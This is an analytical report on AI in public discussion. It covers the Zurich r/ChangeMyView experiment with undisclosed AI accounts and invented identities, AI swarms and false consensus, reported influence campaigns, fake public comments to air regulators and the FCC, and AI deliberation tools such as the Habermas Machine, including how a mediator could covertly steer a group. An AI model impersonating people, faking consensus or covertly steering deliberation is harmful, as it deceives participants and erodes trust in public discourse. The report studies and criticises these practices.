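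Outsiders can't use the archive to recalculate the success rates in the table, because it doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment. It is also unknown whether the comments with invented identities earned more deltas than the rest. If they did, the experiment may have measured the power of false testimony more than that of AI arguments.

### The defence and the case against it

The researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if people did not know about the AI, because malicious users of AI will not label their accounts either. They also pointed out that the posters had asked for counterarguments, that a person had reviewed every comment and that none advocated harmful positions. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

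The main objection is that nobody had agreed to take part. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers falsely claimed that the users had "provided informed consent", which suggests they knew consent mattered. Human review was also a weak safeguard, since the reviewers approved a made-up account of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men.

The moderators also called the experiment unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That overstates the case, since an offline test can't show how a real poster would respond. But researchers aren't entitled to use any means they like to find that out. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams and said they would have refused this one, which suggests that the members would have objected too. Much of the deception was also avoidable, because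 the researchers could have tested whether unlabelled AI arguments persuade people without inventing a rape.

Researchers can study some questions about AI in discussions without hiding the AI from participants. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could widen a debate even when users knew it was AI.

Critics were as concerned about the forum as about its individual members. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research said the accounts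 had misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated, and feared that companies would use the scandal as an excuse to restrict legitimate research.

The harm to individuals probably varied widely. Someone who changed their mind about teachers' pay because of a sound argument may have no reason to change it back. But someone who relied on what a domestic violence shelter worker claimed to have seen has lost that evidence, because the worker didn't exist. The experiment also harmed the forum, because readers now have less reason to believe comments that people really wrote. One Retraction Watch reader wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if such accounts became common.

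### Can readers tell, and does it matter?

Bots were changing Reddit long before language models. ScienceBlog's *Social Media Bots Create More Chatter But Less Meaningful Conversation, Research Shows* describes a University of Notre Dame analysis of nearly 70 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2019. Where content-sharing bots were more active, people interacted with a wider variety of other people but had fewer back-and-forth discussions. A bot would often reply to a post before two people could start a conversation. Bots that enforce rules reduced human moderators' role in shaping community norms.

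These bots were crude and often made no attempt to pass as people. One posted a summary whenever someone linked to Wikipedia. Busy communities may attract both bots and passing visitors, so the bots may not have caused the whole change. Still, the study suggests that automated accounts can make discussion shallower without deceiving or persuading anyone. It can't show what happens when a bot argues as well as a person. Such a bot might keep the exchange going, but the poster would be talking to software instead of another person.

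Readers are not good at recognising AI-written discussions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people looked at pairs of discussions of the same Reddit post, one real and one written by a language model. They identified the real one 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were right more often when the model was GPT-4o (66%) than when it was Llama 3, an open model from Meta (56%). Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

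Both models are now old and had only simple instructions to behave like Reddit users. The test was also easier than real life in one respect, because participants could compare the fake discussion with a genuine one, which forum users can't do. The most successful participants said they had noticed formal language and a lack of sarcasm and personal stories. The Zurich accounts told personal stories constantly, and according to the draft, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the accounts' comments.

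Readers may even prefer the AI's arguments. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) paired human comments that had earned deltas on r/ChangeMyView with new replies to the same posts from three language models. The posts were written before 2016, so no language model could have written the original comments. In 83% of cases, paid readers judged the AI's reply more likely to change the poster's mind.

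However, the human comments had already persuaded the poster, and nobody had tested the AI's replies this way. The result shows what outsiders find persuasive, which may differ from what would persuade the person who holds the opinion. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were also weak by current standards.

Nearly all the AI's replies contained expressions of trust, such as "I understand your perspective", which were rare in the human comments that had earned deltas. Habermas's standard for proper discussion requires participants to mean what they say, and it is doubtful that software can mean such a phrase. If readers take it as a sign of good faith, it misleads them even when the argument that follows is sound.

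### AI swarms and false consensus

The Zurich accounts almost never worked together. Their 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the experiment provides no evidence about what happens when many AI accounts appear to agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) examine this situation in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying their wording. The accounts also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

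Astroturfing means presenting an organised campaign as the spontaneous view of many independent people, and it is much older than AI. The paid actors at the town meeting about a new road were doing it. But actors cost money, and earlier bots could be spotted because they posted the same text at the same time. In the swarm scenario, one operator could run thousands of accounts that each sound like a different person. The accounts could join separate communities, test which messages spread best and like each other's posts.

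A false consensus persuades people because agreement between independent people is good evidence. Suppose each commenter supports a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, so that one supporting comment has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If ten independent commenters all support a claim, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 98%. If one person runs all ten accounts, they count as no more than one supporter, and the reader should move no higher than 60%.

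A counter-swarm might balance the argument, but readers would know even less about what real people think. Officials and journalists who treat online comments as a measure of public opinion could also be misled, and campaigns can send mass comments directly to regulators.

By late 2026 there was good evidence that governments and companies were using AI in this way, but less evidence of complete swarms. In September, *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, in The Indian Express, reported that hundreds of AI agents had opened fake accounts on several platforms and posted about politics with minimal human involvement. American officials and security researchers traced the campaigns to Iran, China and two Israeli companies, one of which said it had been running a safety experiment. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary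 Americans. Most of these claims come from unnamed officials, and the follower count doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a less automated approach. An Iranian group had used ChatGPT for mass commenting and for seven fake journalists, who placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A Russian group had set up a think tank in Latin America. Its human employees wrote most of its material and apparently didn't know who they worked for.

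The lead researcher on the *Science* article also led *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month. It found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were operating at scale. The researchers expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge and AI supplies translation and volume. The campaigns reported in September came closer to a swarm than this suggests, but it is unclear how much their accounts coordinated with each other or learned from people's reactions.

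DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but says it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Russia's human-run operation on Twitter in 2016 is a reason not to assume that they do. About 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout.

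Some of the 2026 campaigns look no more successful. Before the American midterms, a network linked to Russia spread AI-made videos about Democratic candidates. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports that one video had 155,300 views but two likes and no reposts. Researchers concluded that the operators had inflated the view counts.

Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 operation and reply that its human staff could not produce, test and revise messages as fast as AI can. That is plausible, but it shows only that a past failure doesn't rule out future success. They say their claims depend on how platforms are designed and governed. The persuasion experiments can't settle the question, because people give far more attention to a chatbot they talk to for nine minutes than to ten comments they scroll past. A better test would show people a discussion,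 vary how many AI commenters support a position, and measure both the readers' own opinions and their estimates of what others think.

Swarms could also do damage without persuading anyone. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, expects people to become less trusting of unknown voices on social media. He says in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that this could strengthen celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to be heard, even though it might sound like a good thing. Some operators may even want people to discover their fake accounts, because that makes everyone else's look suspicious too.

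### Who is leaving the forums?

The clearest measured decline is in places where people ask practical questions. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, fell by 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024. It also cites an earlier study by Burtch and colleagues, which found that daily visits fell by 12% and new questions by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release.

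A comparison of two months can't show that ChatGPT caused the whole 76.5% drop, because it also includes the effects of every other change in between, such as a moderators' strike in 2023 and protests in 2024 over the site's deal with OpenAI. Question sites were also in trouble before ChatGPT, and Yahoo Answers closed in 2021. Still, a drop this steep fits with programmers turning to chatbots, which can answer a question about an error message in seconds. Programmers can then test the answer by running the code.

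People may stop asking such questions in public because a chatbot is quicker, and not because they fear manipulation. But other people then lose the chance to read, correct or dispute the answer. The person who asked gets one reply from a company's model, where a forum might have offered several competing ones.

It is much less clear that people are abandoning discussions about politics or morality. Burtch and colleagues found that sociable forums held up better than technical ones, perhaps because their members come for the company as well as the answers. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether r/ChangeMyView lost members, or whether its users awarded fewer deltas, after April 2025. Comparing these figures from before and after the announcement would directly test Gilbert's concern.

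Most of the evidence on trust comes from asking people what they expect. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of online communities. Participants used AI for convenience but were less confident in its accuracy, and they still turned to other people when a question was complicated or trust mattered. They expected the communities to keep shrinking. The researchers recruited many participants through those same communities, so the survey probably missed people who had already left.

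In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied mental health forums, where it matters to readers that another person took the trouble to reply. They built a tool that drafts or improves supportive messages and tested it with 15 people. The participants found replies easier to write with the tool, but they expected that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt replies people had written without AI. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". The prediction is based on a few interviews, though Pang and colleagues cite experiments in which merely suspecting AI involvement lowered people's trust in each other.

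Suspicion would do less harm if readers could tell which comments AI wrote. If AI wrote 50 of every 1,000 comments on a forum, and readers judged each comment correctly 61% of the time, the success rate in the test with paired discussions, they would suspect about 31 AI comments and 371 human ones. People would therefore have written 92% of the comments that readers suspected.

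## Public comments on clean-air rules in Southern California

Officials who invite public comments often know as little about who wrote them as forum members do, but their decisions also affect people who never took part. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 it was considering two rules on gas heating. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that runs letter-writing campaigns for paying clients. On 6 June the district's board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

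*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, February 2026) made the campaign widely known. At least three people named as senders had told the district that they knew nothing about the emails. Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails or that they changed the result, though many people now cite the case as an example of AI-written comments defeating a regulation.

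### How the comment procedure worked

Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. According to *‘Putting profit over people’* (Beaumont, 2025), a draft rule from October 2024 would have required zero-emission heaters in new buildings from 2026 and in existing ones a few years later. After heavy opposition, the air district's staff replaced this with sales targets for manufacturers, starting at 30% zero-emission units in 2027 and rising to 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee on gas units, but residents could still have bought them. The district expected this weaker version to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths and 10,200 cases of asthma.

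Under the agenda for the vote, South Coast AQMD's *Hybrid Governing Board Meeting* (2025), anyone could speak for up to three minutes in person, by phone or on Zoom, or write to the clerk by 5 p.m. on the Tuesday before the meeting. Written comments would become part of the official record. The instructions listed no check on who was writing.

Comments can tell officials something their staff have missed, such as the cost of rewiring an old house, and one well-informed letter is enough for that. They also help officials judge how much people care, partly because commenting has always taken some effort, as Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, points out in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Most items on the South Coast agenda attract only a handful of comments, so 20,000 looked like a public outcry.

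Even 20,000 genuine senders would be only about 0.1% of the district's residents, and people who write to regulators are not typical of the rest. The emails could show strong feeling among some residents, but not what most residents wanted. They are also weaker evidence of strong feeling if a campaign did most of the writing and sending.

### What CiviClick offered

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. Platforms like CiviClick find people likely to agree with a client, contact them and make it easy to send officials a letter. In a sponsored article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described contacting more than half a million people from the company's "database of advocates". Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* quotes Klink as saying that CiviClick guaranteed its results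 and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach.

If half a million people produced 20,000 emails, about 4% responded, or fewer if some people sent two. A 4% response rate is slightly below the rate Vector Political reported for its campaign texts, so CiviClick's total is not suspiciously high in itself. But emailing a regulator usually takes more effort than answering a text.

Klink has not said who paid for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas, a gas utility that opposed the rules. This is a good reason to ask whether SoCalGas paid, but it does not show that it did.

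CiviClick advertises AI that helps write custom letters, and the first version of the Los Angeles Times story suggested that the campaign had used it. After publication, Clevinger told the newspaper that AI had not written the campaign's letters. He said confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the company had produced them or contacted people. The newspaper added his denial, but a reprint of the earlier version is still titled *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (Government Technology).

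### Five replies out of 172

The district's staff contacted 172 of the listed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed sending an email, and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed.

If three in five of the 20,000 emails were false, that would be 12,000. But even if the five people were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, or from roughly 3,000 emails to 19,000. They were not a random sample, because another 167 people did not answer. Someone who finds their name on a letter they never wrote has a strong reason to reply, while someone who did write it may not bother, so the 60% figure could be too high. It could also be too low, because if a campaign had made up email addresses, nobody would have received the district's question there.

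The same five replies therefore fit opposite situations:

| | If 10% of the 172 emails were false | If 90% were false |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not written | 17 | 155 |
| Of these, replied to say so | 3 (18%) | 3 (2%) |
| People who had written | 155 | 17 |
| Of these, replied to confirm | 2 (1%) | 2 (12%) |

It is also unclear how staff chose the 172. If they picked the most suspicious emails, the result would not apply to the rest even if everyone had answered. The opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) accurately reports that a majority of those who responded had not sent the comments. That majority was three people, which few readers would guess from the wording.

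Two other details also raised suspicion. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted, and several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address. A careless template could explain the first and a shared mailing system could explain the second, so neither shows that people's names were used without their consent. The district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion about the whole batch, and it did not conclude that AI had written the comments.

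### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he and CiviClick both had a commercial interest in that claim. He later described the emails as part of a larger effort that included opposition from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups.

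The unusual number of emails is also weaker evidence than it seems. Beaumont reports that the rules had drawn more than 12,500 comments, many of which wrongly claimed that homeowners would have to switch to all-electric appliances. It is unclear whether this total overlaps with CiviClick's. Either way, board members already knew that the rules were controversial, so comparing the rules with a routine agenda item exaggerates how much the board learned from the emails.

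In December 2024, months before the vote, SoCalGas employees sent "urgent" requests to mayors and other officials to oppose the rules, which they misleadingly described as a ban on gas heaters. Several local governments copied a letter by a business group's consultant onto their own letterhead. Real governments sent these letters, and no AI was needed to produce them, but a board member who received several might have thought that each government had reached its view independently. The board postponed the vote by six months, and staff weakened the rules.

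Members who voted no gave other reasons. In *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), a statement from his office, Perez cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses, concerns about the electrical grid and a lack of support from local city councils. Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025), by a supporter of the rules, quotes two more opponents. Janet Nguyen spoke of an "affordability crisis", and Patricia Lock Dawson said she had talked to many residents herself. About 250 people joined the meeting, in person or online. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances.

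Politicians rarely admit that an email campaign changed their minds, so these explanations don't rule out an effect. But the five members who voted yes faced the same campaign. If one opponent had switched, the vote would have been a tie, which normally defeats a proposal, so the emails probably changed the result only if they swayed at least two members. The emails may well have added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that the rules would have passed without them.

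### Campaigns in other places

The San Francisco Chronicle reported in March 2026 on a similar campaign against clean-air rules in the Bay Area. A project of the Bay Area Council, a business group, used Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI-written letters. Ten people told the newspaper that they had not written the letters in their names, and one called the letter "forged". The council denied using AI.

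Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that there were at least 85 of these letters. If there were exactly 85, ten denials would mean that at least 12% were false. This estimate is firmer than any from the South Coast check because it doesn't rely on guesses about people who never replied. Green also reports that the oil company Chevron, a member of the council, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle had already exposed the letters by then, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them, though it may have supported the council's later lobbying.

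CiviClick worked on a 2025 campaign for a gas pipeline in North Carolina. When two county commissioners replied to emails from apparent constituents, those people said they had not sent the emails. By August 2026, officials elsewhere were reporting similar problems. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal after reports of fraudulent comments supporting a data centre's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

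Organised letter-writing is not astroturfing by itself. Supporters of clean-air rules do it too. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*, for example, asks readers to send the regulator a letter. A person who reads a prepared letter, agrees with it and sends it has expressed a real opinion, even if a campaigner or an AI wrote it. The serious charge in California is that campaigns used people's names without asking them.

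### The net neutrality comments of 2017

People were submitting fake public comments in huge numbers before today's language models existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some online traffic. Nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments it received were fake, according to *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, an opinion article in The Contrarian. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that both sides had produced fakes. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million, and one college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million under made-up names.

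The FCC repealed the rules, but its chairman had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived. The case therefore shows how easily people could fake comments without AI, but not that the fake comments changed the decision.

As with fake accounts on social media, AI mainly makes it easier to vary the wording, so investigators can no longer rely on finding repeated text or templates. Writing 20,000 different letters by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. A language model could do it in hours and give each supposed sender a different job, street and complaint about heating bills.

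AI can also misstate the views of people who really take part. In August 2026 the Contrarian article's writer tried a website that offered to help people write to California's attorney general about Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The writer typed a short message thanking him for trying to block the merger. The software drafted a letter that urged him to "drop your opposition" and included an invented memory of struggling to find work. The writer noticed, but someone in a hurry might have sent it. If the findings from experiments with opinionated writing assistants apply here, some people who send such letters may also move towards the opinions in them.

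### Investigations and a new law

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the campaign. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) listed what was still unknown, including who had paid, whose names had been used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law. In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request about both California campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March. As of early December, no authority appears to have published a finding on who wrote the South Coast emails or whether the senders had agreed to them.

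Cabaldon introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1159* (2026) the day after the February story appeared, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Agencies also don't have to treat messages from bots as if they came from people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and people may still use AI for their own public records requests, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

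If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the South Coast letters, the new ban would not have applied to them even if every signature had been false, though other laws against fraud or identity theft might have. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill on related grounds. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they objected that it makes public participation harder without doing much about fraud.

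### Checking comments without silencing people

The South Coast district has considered a secure comment portal and a requirement that every commenter prove they are human. Proof of humanity would stop simple bots, but not a person typing in someone else's name. Checking official documents would prevent more impersonation, but it would exclude people who have none or don't want to share them. Privacy is a concern because the district warns in its September 2026 agenda (South Coast AQMD) that it can release commenters' contact details to the public. In the same agenda, the district still invited comments by ordinary email.

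Online comments have made it easier for carers, shift workers and disabled people to take part, and these groups would probably be among the first to give up if commenting became difficult. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public engagement, therefore suggests light checks, such as asking for a postcode. Honest people can pass these checks easily, but so can a company with a database of names and addresses.

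A confirmation link sent to each commenter's email address would be more useful, as long as the campaign did not control the address. It takes one click, but many people would ignore it. If the district had counted only confirmed emails in its check, it would have kept 2 of the 172. An immediate request would get more answers than one sent months later, though requiring confirmation would still exclude some genuine comments. It also would not catch a letter like the one about Paramount, because a real person would have sent it.

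Checking a sample is less of a burden, since the agency never contacts most commenters. If staff picked 100 emails at random and reached nearly all the listed senders, they could estimate the share of false emails to within about 10 percentage points. This would take repeated phone calls, because most people would ignore a single email. The board would then know how far to discount the total, but not which of the unchecked emails were false.

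Officials could also judge comments by content and count each argument once. Twenty thousand emails about the cost of a new heater would then carry no more weight than one good letter about it, and faking them would be pointless. Staff could check the claim that the rules banned gas heaters without knowing who had made it. But a campaign could still use AI to produce hundreds of different objections, and staff would have to read them all. This approach also favours people who argue well, which was Young's objection to Habermas. It could give too little weight to a tenant who writes only "I can't afford this", even though that is important for the board to know.

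Elected officials have good reason to care how many people hold a view, but counting emails is a poor way to find out. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would measure opinion in the district to within about three percentage points, if most of them answered.

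## The Habermas Machine and other attempts to help people deliberate

A survey can show officials how many residents hold a view, but respondents don't hear each other's reasons. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group discusses a public issue together. Assemblies are slow and expensive, though, and few people can take part.

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator designed to do part of this work quickly and cheaply. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, whose ideal was free discussion among equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK and published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their results are the best evidence so far that AI can help a group deliberate.

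### From private opinions to a group statement

A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the drafts.
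4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts.
5. The members rank the statements they receive, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner, and the machine drafts and selects revised statements.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

Suppose three neighbours are discussing whether to close the road outside a primary school. Draft A would close it to cars all day, and Draft B only when children arrive and leave. The second model predicts how much each neighbour would agree with each draft, on a scale from 1 to 7.

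| | Draft A | Draft B | Predicted first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 7 | 5 | A |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | A |
| Carol | 1 | 5 | B |
| Average | 4.7 | 5.0 | |

Draft A wins by two votes to one, although draft B has the higher average. The machine counts only the rankings, partly because people could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Carol's fierce objection therefore counts no more than Ben's slight preference. She can still explain in the criticism stage that she couldn't drive to her own house. The machine might then propose closing the road to everyone except residents, which all three might prefer.

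A wrong prediction can also change the result. If Ben really prefers draft B, a single mistake has changed the winner. A 2026 essay on the machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If so, those people's votes would in effect count for less.

### Mediators, majorities and minorities

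To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as its mediator. The mediators received some training, and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. Another 155 people, who had not taken part, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

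The human mediators were not professionals, and a professional would probably also have asked questions. The machine's more important advantage may be speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while the mediators needed several minutes.

Criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers asked 50 more groups to write criticisms and then compare statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the criticisms. The groups still preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account.

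Members' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person changing sides changes the score by 40. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

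Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views doesn't seem to explain the convergence. However, convergence also occurred when groups preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the private mediation procedure may matter more than the AI.

These were changes in opinions on public policy, measured straight after the discussions. They do not show that anyone's values changed or that the new opinions lasted.

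On average, 29% of a group held the minority position. The researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to estimate how far each statement leaned towards either side. The minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own opinions tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

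That could be a fair outcome, or it could mean that a considerate statement is a good way to win over dissenters. The researchers found no link between how many of a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its members moved towards the majority's view.

They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. Agreement that the UK should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, so the changes did not all favour one political side. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

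The test did not detect a link between slant in the machine's statements and these shifts, though it could have missed a small effect. Every group used the machine, so it is also unclear how opinions would have shifted in an ordinary discussion.

### Agreement without a conversation

Members of these groups never talk to each other. Carol's neighbours can approve a statement that lets her drive home without asking her about it. *Computation and Deliberation*, a 2026 essay in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. It accepts that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than a meeting, but points out that people may be more honest when they aren't trying to impress anyone. A group that only has to agree on a text can probably do without friendship, but neighbours who must live with the result may need to trust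 each other.

Another objection comes from Habermas's own theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not want people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. A system that rewards agreement may therefore work against the free exchange of reasons he had in mind.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This answers only part of the objection, because the machine selects statements by how much members are predicted to like them. It will therefore produce a clear account of a disagreement only if members are predicted to like that account.

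Larger groups make this problem harder. The 2026 essay warns that seeking approval from a large group could produce short, bland statements that almost everyone could endorse, such as "we want our children to be safe". It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. However, if three people at each table objected and the tables' statements left this out, the objections of 300 people would be missing from the next stage.

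*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and they get a weekly email with one of its recent actions to check. By late May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

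Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, the agents may have been filling gaps with the language model's usual answer. If so, agreement among 50 agents is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people.

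### How a mediator can steer a group

Neither draft about the school road proposes leaving it open and adding a pedestrian crossing, so no voting rule can choose that option. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarises work by Palomo Hernández, who argues that a system's training data, voting rule and goal all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

Someone could also steer a group on purpose. The Habermas Machine chooses from many drafts, much as some chatbots in the British persuasion study did, but with a different goal. Suppose it writes 32 drafts, and nearly everyone in the group would endorse any of five. A council could set the machine to pick whichever of the five is closest to the council's existing plan. The group's members would sincerely approve the result without ever learning about the other four.

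Publishing all the drafts and predicted rankings would make this easier to catch. The essay suggests showing members the predictions about their own preferences so they can correct mistakes. This would not help if some members were covert AI accounts like those on Reddit, because the machine would give each account a full vote.

Steering can also happen when nobody intends it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 879 people who discussed how to divide $7,200 in real donations. Each person split a budget among three charities, discussed it by text with two others for five minutes, and then split it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

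In the larger of the two experiments, 225 groups each completed three rounds with different charities. One round had no facilitator, one had an AI that summarised the discussion, and one had an AI that mostly asked questions when people agreed too quickly or gave no reasons. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first round's discussion.

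Participants still preferred the rounds with an AI. Many said it made sure everyone was heard, although messages were no more evenly spread among members than in rounds without one. People also wrote slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

The AI facilitators did change some of the donations. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning AI than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising AI. The transcripts suggest that one person's unusual proposal looked more official once an AI repeated it.

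Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis. It compared nine charities across two AI facilitators, and about one of those 18 comparisons would probably be statistically significant by chance. These two results were much stronger than significance requires (*p* < 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nobody knows the right way to divide the money, so the experiment can't show whether the AI distorted or improved the groups' judgement. But members could not have noticed the effect, because no group discussed the same charities twice.

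### Help in ordinary online discussions

Most online discussions do not have to end in a joint decision, so AI could help just by improving what people read and write. Vuk and colleagues tested ArgumentBot, which adds arguments that a group has missed. They asked 66 experts for arguments about using AI in healthcare and turned the answers into a list. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot picked an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

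In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 distinct arguments and groups without it averaged 14.7. In the second, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot averaged 15.4 and groups with it averaged 16.2 to 17.4, depending on how the researchers presented it. The bot introduced up to three arguments in each discussion, so people may mostly have taken up its suggestions instead of thinking of new points themselves. That would still widen the debate, but the people who compiled the list of arguments would decide in which directions.

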